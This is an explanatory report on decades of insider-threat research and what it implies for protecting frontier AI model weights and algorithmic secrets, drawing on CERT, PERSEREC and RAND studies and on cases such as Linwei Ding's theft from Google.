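# What decades of insider threat cases imply for protecting frontier AI model weights

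## Insiders, model weights and the records of past cases

An insider is a person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. Most insiders never harm anyone. Those who do have an advantage over outsiders, because firewalls and door locks exist mainly to keep strangers out and employees tend to know which rules nobody enforces. American researchers have collected cases of theft, sabotage and espionage by insiders since the 1980s, often with government funding, and European bodies have done similar work. The companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier developers) now face the same problem. An insider could take their trained models, which are very large files of numbers, or the unpublished methods used to build them.

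Organisations that study insiders define the term differently, so they count different cases. CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, counts only malicious insiders. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) gives CERT's definition: a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who had authorised access to a network, system or data, and who intentionally misused or exceeded that access in a way that damaged the organisation's information or systems. This excludes outsiders who break into the network and employees who accidentally leave a laptop on a train.

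British definitions are looser. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) was the UK government's adviser on protective security, and its *Reducing Insider Risk* also counts as an insider someone who only intends to exploit legitimate access. *Insider risk mitigation digital learning*, from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), counts anyone whose access would let them cause damage, whether or not they intend to.

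The *Insider Threat Study* (2018) from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, sorts insiders into five profiles: theft of intellectual property, sabotage, espionage, fraud and unintentional harm.

- Theft: Trzeciak (2011), in *The Insider Threat*, a CERT presentation, describes a research scientist who downloaded 38,000 documents containing trade secrets, with a value of $400 million, before going to work for a competitor.
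- Sabotage: an oil-exploration company rejected a contractor's request for a permanent job. After the contract ended, the contractor planted malicious code that temporarily disabled the company's industrial control systems. This case is also Trzeciak's, as is the next.
- Fraud: seven employees of a US driver-licensing office sold more than 200 fake licences for more than $1 million.
- Espionage: John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled coded messages, spied for 20 years until his arrest in 1985. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers Walker and 208 others.
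- Careless disclosure: a researcher explains an unpublished training method to a friend at a party, or leaves too much on a conference slide. Nobody meant any harm, and the method is out all the same.

These categories overlap. CERT counts industrial espionage as theft of intellectual property, so its database would list an engineer who copies designs for a foreign company under that heading. Herbig might list the same engineer under economic espionage. The distinction matters more to an AI developer when it is trying to anticipate who might copy its model weights and why than during the copying itself, since the same download could serve a new employer or a foreign intelligence service. Fraud is the category least relevant to AI models, but it makes up the largest part of CERT's database, so readers of CERT's totals need to know that they include it.

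### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the file of finished weights can run and modify the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about developing a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

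A thief avoids all of that and, according to RAND, needs only the weights, enough computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Running the model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. A competent thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can watch the queries, block dangerous ones, close a customer's account or withdraw the model entirely, but they can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. Changing the passwords after the theft does nothing, and an arrest recovers only the copies that the police can find. By 2024 RAND had identified one clear example of a leading model that had "irreversibly leaked", a Meta language model in March 2023, and one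 arguable example, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011) note more generally in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* that recovery from a loss of confidentiality is often difficult or impossible. After sabotage, by contrast, a company with good backups can often restore what it lost.

The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which helps defenders because unauthorised copying is easier to notice and block. Most people who work with a model do not need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them access through software instead of direct access to the weights.

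Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights report, calls them algorithmic insights and divides them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improve training itself. Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply, and still others make the finished model run faster or answer better. These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed standard of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company one year behind on methods would need about three times the computing power to get the same result.

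These secrets pose a distinct security problem because a person can often carry one out in their head. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave the example of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data would not detect that leak. The researchers also saw no strong correlation between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Some secrets are too large to memorize. A custom training system, for example, might run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy much like any other file.

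Anyone with the necessary hardware can use stolen weights immediately, but using a stolen training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief who lacks these can benefit only by selling the method to someone who has them. For anyone who can use it, though, the method may improve every model they build from then on, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge certain methods more valuable, in some respects, than any single set of weights. The advantage can last from a few weeks to several years, depending on when others discover the same method.

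Exfiltration is the usual term for moving protected data out of an organisation without permission. An employee who is authorised to read a file still exfiltrates it by passing it to an unauthorised person.

### RAND's attacker grades and security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it, so RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the grade with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attack grades unchanged and built a parallel scale of security levels for algorithmic secrets.

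| Attacker grade | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
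| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative. SL1 requires sensible use of ordinary commercial security products. At SL2 the organisation applies good industry practice everywhere and keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. SL3 cuts the number of people with access, puts copy-resistant software between them and the weights, and adds a programme aimed at insiders. SL4 isolates the weights further and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND is less confident about SL5. It says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for (at SL2 and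 SL4, most of them), whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations at the highest grade.

RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates. A disgruntled engineer has no hacking team or million-dollar budget, but already has the access that a syndicate would have to spend months trying to obtain. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same, but it concedes that the measures overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark includes everything needed for both. SL2 leaves insiders out completely, so meeting it does not imply protection against a developer's own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

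The grades describe operations, so the same insider can fall under different grades, which is easy to miss in the table. An engineer who acts alone falls under OC3. If a foreign intelligence service bribes, blackmails or plants that engineer, the operation has the resources of OC4 or OC5, and SL3 offers no assurance of protection against those. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placement of job candidates as routes of attack.

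To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and asked them to help score how feasible each route of attack was for each grade of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND usually put a protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that the measure blocks. It also looked for real examples of each route, and experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. But an example shows only that something can happen. The case collections are better evidence of what insiders have usually done, and in what circumstances.

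### The case collections

Researchers on corporate insiders rely most on CERT's database. It began in 2001 as a joint study with the US Secret Service, which supplied 150 case files from critical industries such as banking, covering 1996 to 2002. By January 2009 the team had added about 100 more cases, most of them from 2003 to 2007. The total had passed 550 by February 2011 and later passed 700. To be included, an incident must have taken place in a US organisation and a US court must have found the insider guilty, according to CERT's *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to its book on insider threats.

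CERT published two counts by type of crime in 2011, one from Hanley and colleagues and one from Trzeciak.

| Type of crime | February 2011 | October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of computer systems | 120 | 134 |
| Fraud | 168 | 248 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 83 | 84 |
| Other | 42 | 54 |
| National security espionage | Left out | 120 |

The database gained 80 fraud cases in eight months but only one case of intellectual property theft. The team probably added a batch of fraud cases, rather than fraud itself surging. The proportions in the database therefore likely reflect how the team collected cases at least as much as how often each crime occurs. The percentages in Trzeciak's slides also don't match the counts in the same slides. The slides give sabotage as 35% of the cases other than espionage, fraud as 40% and theft of intellectual property as 18%, but the counts work out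 to 26%, 48% and 16%.

Two features of the CERT data matter especially for AI developers. First, CERT counts theft of intellectual property only when an insider uses information technology to steal it, which excludes a scientist who memorises a method and repeats it to a new employer. Second, studies that draw on the database can exclude more cases. Hanley and colleagues started with 64 theft cases and kept the 50 in which the crime would probably have left traces that monitoring software could detect. This was reasonable because they wanted to know what monitoring could catch, but it means their sample resembles the theft of weights far more than the theft of ideas.

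The files also vary in depth. Some draw on investigators' notes and interviews, others on little more than press reports. The team gives each case a rough score for the quality of its information. If a file has no record of a quarrel with a manager, for example, the quarrel may not have happened, or reporters may not have asked about it.

The longest record of insider cases is of spies. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, was founded in 1986 because of the Walker case. It has published four reports on Americans who committed espionage. The first, in 1992, covered 117 people, the next two covered 150 and 173, and Herbig's 2017 report covered 209. Those 209 people began spying between 1947 and 2015, an average of about three a year. The 2017 report relies on open sources such as newspapers, biographies and published case histories.

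PERSEREC does not insist on a conviction, which makes its rule broader than CERT's. A person can enter the record in any of five ways:

- a conviction for espionage, conspiracy or an attempt, or an admission of intent to spy
- prosecution for espionage, followed by suicide before the trial or sentencing finished
- clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage without any prosecution, for instance because the person defected, died, received immunity or simply retired
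- clear evidence of espionage and an initial charge to match, but prosecution for a lesser offence after a plea bargain
- a charge of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, with evidence that the person collected information and meant to pass it on

The 209 include people who attempted espionage but never handed anything over. The meaning of espionage has also widened over the period. Classic espionage, the passing of national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 94% of those who began before 1980, 95% of those who began in the 1980s and 78% of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig attributes the drop to the authorities increasingly treating other acts as espionage, including leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign state. The figures for recent years are probably still too low, because the report lists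 people by the year they began, not the year they were arrested, and some of the 36 people added after 2008 had begun long before then.

A second PERSEREC collection, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), deals more directly with exfiltration. It covers Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017.

Britain's counterpart is the CPNI Insider Data Collection Study of 2013. CPNI reviewed insider acts from the UK and overseas to find out how and why each had happened and what could have prevented it. The study's definition of an insider doesn't require a criminal conviction, a link to a foreign power or the use of a computer, so in principle it could include acts that both American collections would exclude. The study also separated people who took a job to do harm from people who saw an opportunity once they were inside, a distinction that NPSA still quotes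 in its guidance to employers.

Civil lawsuits provide a different sort of record. David Almeling and fellow lawyers studied trade secret litigation in US courts, using judges' written opinions to see whether the person accused of taking the secret was an employee, a business partner or a stranger. Cases like these are brought because the owner discovered a loss, could name a suspect and thought a lawsuit worth the expense. The accused need not have committed a crime, and some of them won.

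CERT had 120 espionage cases in October 2011, and many of the people in them presumably also appear among Herbig's 209, so these collections should not be added together.

In every collection, nearly all the cases involve someone who was caught. Herbig accepts that other American spies remain undiscovered. CERT records a discovered case only if it also reached a court. In a 2010 survey cited by Hanley and colleagues, organisations reported handling 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Such incidents seldom become public, so CERT can seldom record them.

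## Theft by employees who are about to leave

Employees who steal intellectual property often do it in their last weeks at the company. CERT's main evidence comes from 48 American cases, which *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines in detail. In 56% of these cases, the insider stole at least some of the material within a month of leaving. Across all insider crimes in CERT's database, the share was 9%.

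Moore and colleagues worked from court records and press reports, and kept only US prosecutions with sources good enough to show what had happened. They warn that nobody can generalise from these cases to insider theft as a whole "with any degree of confidence".

### The thieves and what they took

Most of the 48 were ordinary staff who used the access their jobs gave them. About 92% were men, 56% held technical positions, and 75% were current employees when they stole. Almost three-quarters had authorised access to the material at the time, compared with 31% across CERT's whole database, and 79% took something from their own area of work. None needed a system administrator's special powers. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, an extract on InformIT from the CERT team's book, also reports no theft of intellectual property by a system administrator anywhere in the database, but adds that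 administrators may be stealing without being caught.

The thieves took software or source code in 31% of the cases, and product information such as designs and formulas in another 31%. They took business plans in 17% and customer data in 15%. Very few tried to sell what they took, although the CERT team had expected them to be after money. They wanted a business advantage, and by the time of the theft 65% had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company. The median loss was $337,000, but a few very large cases pulled the average up to $13.5 million.

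These thefts are hard to spot because they look like ordinary work. Where investigators could establish the time, 78% of the thefts took place during working hours, and 65% of the insiders stole at the workplace. The thefts were often discovered without the help of software, when a customer complained, a colleague noticed something odd, or a new competitor suddenly appeared. In one case, former colleagues saw the thief demonstrating a slightly altered version of their own product at a trade show. Non-technical employees discovered 72% of the thefts for which CERT could identify the discoverer.

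Discovery of this kind may make thefts look more clustered around departures than they are. A company that sees a former engineer selling a product like its own will review that engineer's last weeks of activity. It has much less reason to check on someone who copied the same files and stayed. The 56% therefore describes the thefts that reached court and is a weaker guide to how much copying happens at other times.

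For the ways in which copies left the building, the best source is the overlapping set of 50 cases from Hanley and colleagues.

| Route out | Share of the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Work email | 30% |
| Removable media, such as CDs and thumb drives | 30% |
| Remote connection to the company network | 28% |
| Laptop carried out of the workplace | 20% |
| Other file transfer, such as an upload to a website | 6% |

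Nearly half of the thieves who used email also took material another way, most often on a laptop. Thieves took business plans almost entirely over the network, but more often carried source code and finished software out on a device, perhaps because those files were larger. Only six of the 50 case files contained clear information about how the insider hid the theft. One of the more careful thieves, a programmer at an investment bank who had already resigned, used a script to compress and merge source code files, then encrypted, renamed and uploaded them to an outside server.

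### The entitled independent

Moore and colleagues could not find one pattern that fitted all 48 cases, so they described two. They call the insider in 27 of the cases an "entitled independent", someone who acts mainly alone and takes material to a new job or a side business. The theft develops in four steps:

1. The employee joins the organisation wanting to contribute and puts time into a product, until it starts to feel like personal property. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One employee whom the researchers considered a serious risk had heard from the employer that his work had saved the company "millions of dollars".
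2. The employer turns down a request for a raise, a promotion or a move, or threatens layoffs. The employee becomes dissatisfied and less loyal.
3. The employee looks for other work. An offer from a competitor makes the material more useful, so the desire to take it grows.
4. The employee copies the material shortly before leaving, with little planning and usually without lying about it.

Only 33% of the entitled independents had shown signs of dissatisfaction, so an employer watching for unhappy staff would have missed two out of three. About a third used what they took to get a new job or to help a new employer, but 37% took it just in case they ever needed it.

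The evidence for the sense of entitlement that gives the group its name is fairly weak. The researchers had interviews in some cases, and a few thieves made their feelings obvious. One, who had stolen and marketed his employer's software, wrote a long manuscript declaring his innocence and accusing everyone at the trial of lying. For the group as a whole, Moore and colleagues rely on the finding that 60% had either helped develop the material or signed an agreement about who owned it. Only 37% had helped develop what they stole, and signing an agreement that your employer owns your work is not much of a sign that you think you own it.

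Forty-one per cent of the entitled independents had signed such an agreement and stole anyway, so some people will sign and still feel free to take their employer's files. This doesn't show that the agreements are useless, because nobody knows how many employees signed one and took nothing. Less than a quarter of the group tried to deceive the employer. One who did told his manager that he had no new job to go to, after telling a colleague that he was joining a competitor. If the manager and the colleague had shared what he told them, the company would have had a warning.

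### The ambitious leader

In the other 21 cases, a leader, who may be an employee or an outsider, recruits insiders into a larger plan. At one securities firm, the head of the public finance department organised his staff to collect documents for a competitor, then sent in resignation letters for himself and all of them over one weekend. They all started work at the competitor the following week. In another case, an outsider with a fictitious company persuaded a job-hunting employee to send him large amounts of her employer's confidential information.

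The early steps resemble those of the entitled independent, except that a promise of greater rewards takes the place of dissatisfaction. The plan then grows:

1. The leader decides what the new business or employer needs. In 52% of these cases the aim was a competing product or the victim's clients, in 38% it was to help a competitor that the insider was already working with, and in 10% it was a sale.
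2. If no single participant can reach all the material, the leader recruits colleagues or seeks more access. In 52% of the cases, the lead insider had authorisation for only part of what the plan required. One asked her supervisor for a place on a special project with highly sensitive information, just weeks before she left the country with a company laptop and numerous documents.
3. As the participants invest more time and come to depend on each other, backing out gets harder. Moore and colleagues borrow this step from psychological research on sunk costs, and say they cannot be sure that it operated in these cases.
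4. The participants copy the material, often over a longer period, and hide what they are doing.

An employer has more chances to notice this kind of plan. In all 21 cases, the researchers found at least one observable act or event that came before the theft. Dividing access among staff should add to these chances, because the leader then has to recruit more people or ask for permissions that the job doesn't require.

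| Feature of the case | Entitled independent (27 cases) | Ambitious leader (21 cases) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole despite an agreement on ownership | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Stole from own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Helped to develop the stolen material | 37% | 62% | 48% |
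| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Deceived the employer explicitly | 22% | 43% | 31% |

The groups are small, so a few cases can change the percentages a lot. The 10% of ambitious leader cases with signs of dissatisfaction is two people. Moore and colleagues also suggest that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to take material they helped to develop, but their own figures are 37% for entitled independents and 62% for ambitious leaders. A feeling of ownership might well matter in both groups, but it does little to distinguish them.

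The label "ambitious leader" is also broader than it sounds. Twelve of the 21 thefts in this group were meant to benefit a foreign company or government, and the researchers included all twelve because they regarded an attachment to another country as a form of recruitment. Only about nine of the 48 thieves worked with another insider, so at least a dozen of the ambitious leader cases involved no second employee.

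### A 30-day check on leavers

If thefts cluster around departures, an employer can concentrate its monitoring there instead of trying to watch everyone. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), in *Insider Threat Control*, turned this idea into a rule that a company can run on its email logs. The rule raises an alert when four conditions hold together:

- the sender is an employee who is leaving
- the message went out in the 30 days before the employee's departure
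- the recipient is outside the organisation
- the sender's outgoing mail that day exceeds a set size, for which they suggest starting at 20 to 50 kilobytes

Restricting the search to leavers matters because searching the whole workforce would produce many false alarms. Even so, the 50-kilobyte limit is low. Many photographs are larger than that, so a leaver who emails a few holiday pictures home could set off the alert. Fifty kilobytes is also about 8,000 words of plain text, which is more than enough to describe a training method.

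Security staff do not always learn from personnel systems who is leaving. In the sample version of the rule, the search therefore starts from the log entry created when someone disables an employee's account, and covers the previous 30 days. Accounts are normally disabled once the employee has left, and by then any stolen files are already gone. Hanley and Montelibano also describe an earlier trigger, a list of all accounts due to expire within 30 days, but it works only if the company sets an expiry date as soon as an employee resigns. If an employee gives two weeks' notice, more than half of their last 30 days has passed before the company knows they are leaving, and it can review that period only if it has kept the logs.

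Hanley and Montelibano do not say what share of thefts the rule would have covered, but the two CERT studies allow a rough estimate. In one set of cases, 56% of the insiders stole within a month of leaving, and in the other, 30% used work email. If timing and method were unrelated, about 17% of cases would meet both conditions. The real share could be lower, or it could be higher if people in a hurry were especially likely to use email, but it could not exceed the 30% who used email.

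A broader review of a leaver's activity would catch more. Moore, Hanley and Mundie (2012), in *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, add large downloads to laptops or removable media and uploads to personal webmail. If that review worked perfectly, it could cover about the full 56%, but it would still miss the other 44%. In some of the cases it did cover, it would find only the end of a longer theft, since 29% of the insiders in the 48-case study had started more than a month before they left. Finding the last batch may lead investigators to the earlier ones and may help in court, but it does not recover a secret that a competitor has had for half a year.

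The scheme also has drawbacks. Staff may resent the monitoring, and a company that demands more consent than its competitors may find it harder to hire. Thieves who learn about the 30-day window can steal outside it. The 2012 report predicts that the rule will deter at least as many people as it teaches to be stealthy, but it offers no data on this, and it states that no organisation was known to have put the full scheme into everyday use. A stricter employer could cut off access the moment someone resigns. The company would then lose a proper handover and some goodwill, and the cutoff would not affect anything the employee copied before resigning.

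### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer shows how much a check like this can miss. Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on improving the machine-learning efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which companies train many AI models, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026).

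Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes this trial evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files covered the hardware and software behind large AI models rather than the models themselves. They described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its GPU systems, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between the machines at high speed.

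Ding had other jobs that Google didn't know about. Around June 2022, soon after the uploads began, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer at a young technology company in China. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company there and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

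Prosecutors alleged in the March 2024 indictment that Ding avoided notice by copying material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. They also said that another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. By their account, Google discovered the earlier uploads only when its investigators searched his past network activity, after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. In CERT's cases too, somebody usually notices the new business before anyone checks the logs.

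On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, hailed the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). But on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years.

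The court had set Ding's sentencing for 1 September. In October 2026 the US sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

CERT would probably class Ding as an ambitious leader, because he dealt secretly with one company, founded another, and kept up the deception for well over a year. But he doesn't fit the picture of an organiser with a team. The prosecutors' summary of the trial evidence mentions no other Google employee who took files, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Though disorganised and working largely alone, he took more than 2,000 pages and kept his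 job for about eight months after uploading the last of them.

The mismatch in timing matters more. A review of Ding's email over his last 30 days would have missed the uploads, both because he used a cloud account instead of email and because he had finished uploading months before. The December download did fall within a month of his resignation, so a researcher might well count this among the thefts that cluster around departure. But Ding was then moving files from his own account to his own computer, long after they had left Google's control. The 56% in CERT's study may include other thefts like this, where the recorded date falls within the window but the useful time to intervene was before it.

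Ding's outside roles would have been a better warning than his departure. A company can ask staff to declare other jobs and can look for their names on the websites of new competitors before anyone resigns. An employee who wants to hide a second job will not declare it, but founding a company usually means telling investors, who tend to tell other people.

### Disputes at xAI, Apple and OpenAI

Several more recent disputes look closer to CERT's typical case, although they rest on allegations. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files to personal storage shortly before resigning, with a job at OpenAI already arranged. If that is right, Li resembles an entitled independent in timing and destination, though the timing doesn't show whether Li felt entitled to the files. Checking only work email would also have missed files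 that went to personal storage by another route.

Apple and OpenAI are in a dispute over hardware in which each accuses people who moved to the other. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that former Apple staff had taken hardware secrets with them. It named Chang Liu and Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, among others. OpenAI disputes this. According to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

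In a court filing on 14 October, OpenAI made an accusation of its own about an unnamed employee who came from Apple, stayed for six months and went back (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). OpenAI alleges that this person sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on their last day, and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple managers. Apple denies the claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers.

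Also on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and the two sides arranged for forensic copies of the devices of 14 staff who may hold Apple data. The agreement is not a finding that anyone stole anything. Stanciuc reports that a trial is likely in October 2027.

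The timing in OpenAI's allegation is what the 30-day rule was designed to catch. If the employee sent the files by work email, more than 100 of them would very likely have exceeded the size limit. But an alert on an employee's final night gives a security team hours at most to respond. The alleged presentation to Apple would not have appeared in the email logs, and it might have relied only on what the employee remembered.

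Apple's allegation against the wider group is closer to the ambitious leader pattern, in which a competitor or former colleague gets several people to leave together. But when a company hires many engineers from one rival, some will probably still have old files on a personal device through carelessness, and a dozen such people can look like a conspiracy. CERT's 48 cases cannot help distinguish carelessness from conspiracy, because they include no departing employees who kept files by accident.

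## Sabotage and how employers handle grievances

Insiders who sabotage an employer's systems are usually angry with that employer, and many act after they have left. The main evidence comes from *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint study by the US Secret Service and CERT. It examined 49 American incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or a particular person.

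The researchers started from the damage and traced each case back towards the moment the insider first had the idea. They used court records, investigators' files and news reports, and they interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 law enforcement agencies and prosecutors' offices. They interviewed only one saboteur, so most of what they report about motives comes from people who suffered or investigated the attacks.

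### The 49 incidents

Of the saboteurs, 86% held technical jobs; 38% were system administrators and 21% were programmers. CERT found no system administrators among the intellectual property thieves it studied, so the two crimes seem to attract different people. They also happen in different circumstances, as a comparison with CERT's 48 theft cases shows.

| Feature of the case | Theft of intellectual property (48 cases) | Sabotage (49 incidents) |
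|---|---|---|
| Still worked for the organisation | 75% | 41% |
| Held a technical job | 56% | 86% |
| Had authorised access at the time | Almost 75% | 43% |
| Acted during working hours | 78% | 42% |
| Showed dissatisfaction (theft) or held a grievance (sabotage) | 23% | 85% |

The last row compares two different measures, because a person can hold a grievance without showing it. But other people saw 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled, still more than double the figure for thieves.

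The other 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors. Employers had fired 48% of this group and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned. Keeney and colleagues identified an event or series of events that triggered the insider's actions in 92% of all the incidents, most often a firing (47%), a dispute with the employer (20%) or a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. One company told the graphic artist who had built its website that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day, he logged in remotely, deleted information and put his own text and pictures on the site.

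Keeney and colleagues found that 62% of the saboteurs they studied planned their attacks in advance. The most costly case they describe involved a system administrator at a defence manufacturer, who resented his shrinking role in a network he had built alone. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. He also planted a logic bomb, which is malicious code that waits for a set time or condition. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, the code deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Most losses were much smaller, and 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less.

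Colleagues often had some warning. Four out of five saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried somebody, such as arriving late, arguing or working badly, and in nearly all of those cases somebody at work had noticed. In 31% of the incidents, another person, usually a co-worker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities. One in five saboteurs made a direct threat, but they made it to third parties, and only one threatened the target face to face.

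Employers also often failed to shut insiders out when they left. In 26% of the incidents, the insider was able to attack after leaving because nobody had disabled their access. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it and the insider got in anyway, often with a colleague's password, a shared account or a secret account set up earlier. In about two-thirds of the 26 cases where Keeney and colleagues could check, the employer had not changed shared passwords when the person left. One insider had told management about a security flaw that nobody fixed, and he used it to attack the company after it fired him.

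### From disappointment to attack

CERT researchers later tried to explain how an ordinary employee gets to this point. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, took the 30 incidents with the fullest files and built a model called MERIT, short for Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat. It is a diagram of causes that feed back into one another, and it runs roughly as follows:

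1. An employee comes to expect something, such as free use of the company's computers, control over a network or a large bonus. If managers keep giving way, the expectation grows.
2. Something puts a stop to it. A new supervisor may enforce rules that everyone had ignored, or the promotion may go to someone else. The employee becomes disgruntled.
3. The disgruntlement shows in quarrels, absences or a sudden drop in the quality of work.
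4. Managers respond with a sanction, such as a reprimand, a demotion or restrictions on computer access. They want the behaviour to stop, and sometimes it does. With other employees, the sanction deepens the anger, the behaviour gets worse and more sanctions follow.
5. The employee prepares an attack by creating secret accounts, installing remote-access tools or tampering with backups. Each hidden way into the system makes the next piece of preparation harder to spot.
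6. The employee attacks, most often after losing the job.

Some hidden access paths are created innocently. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak give the example of a manager who lets a software developer have the administrator password during a busy period. Nobody records who has the password, and when the manager moves to another company, no one else at the original company knows that the developer can log in as an administrator.

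The researchers found unmet expectations in all 30 cases, a stressful event in 97% and technical preparation that the employer missed in 87%. But "unmet expectations" includes disappointment about pay, privacy, deadlines or relations with colleagues, and almost any office has someone who is disappointed about one of these. The study has no comparison group of disappointed employees who never damaged anything, so it cannot show how well disgruntlement predicts an attack.

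Choosing the fullest files may also have made the pattern look more regular. The 2008 report finds a "personal predisposition" to malicious behaviour in all 30 cases, but the slides *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) list such predispositions as unknown in at least two out of five sabotage cases. Both use a very broad category that covers arrests and bullying, but also panic attacks, seizures and poor personal hygiene, which many harmless employees have.

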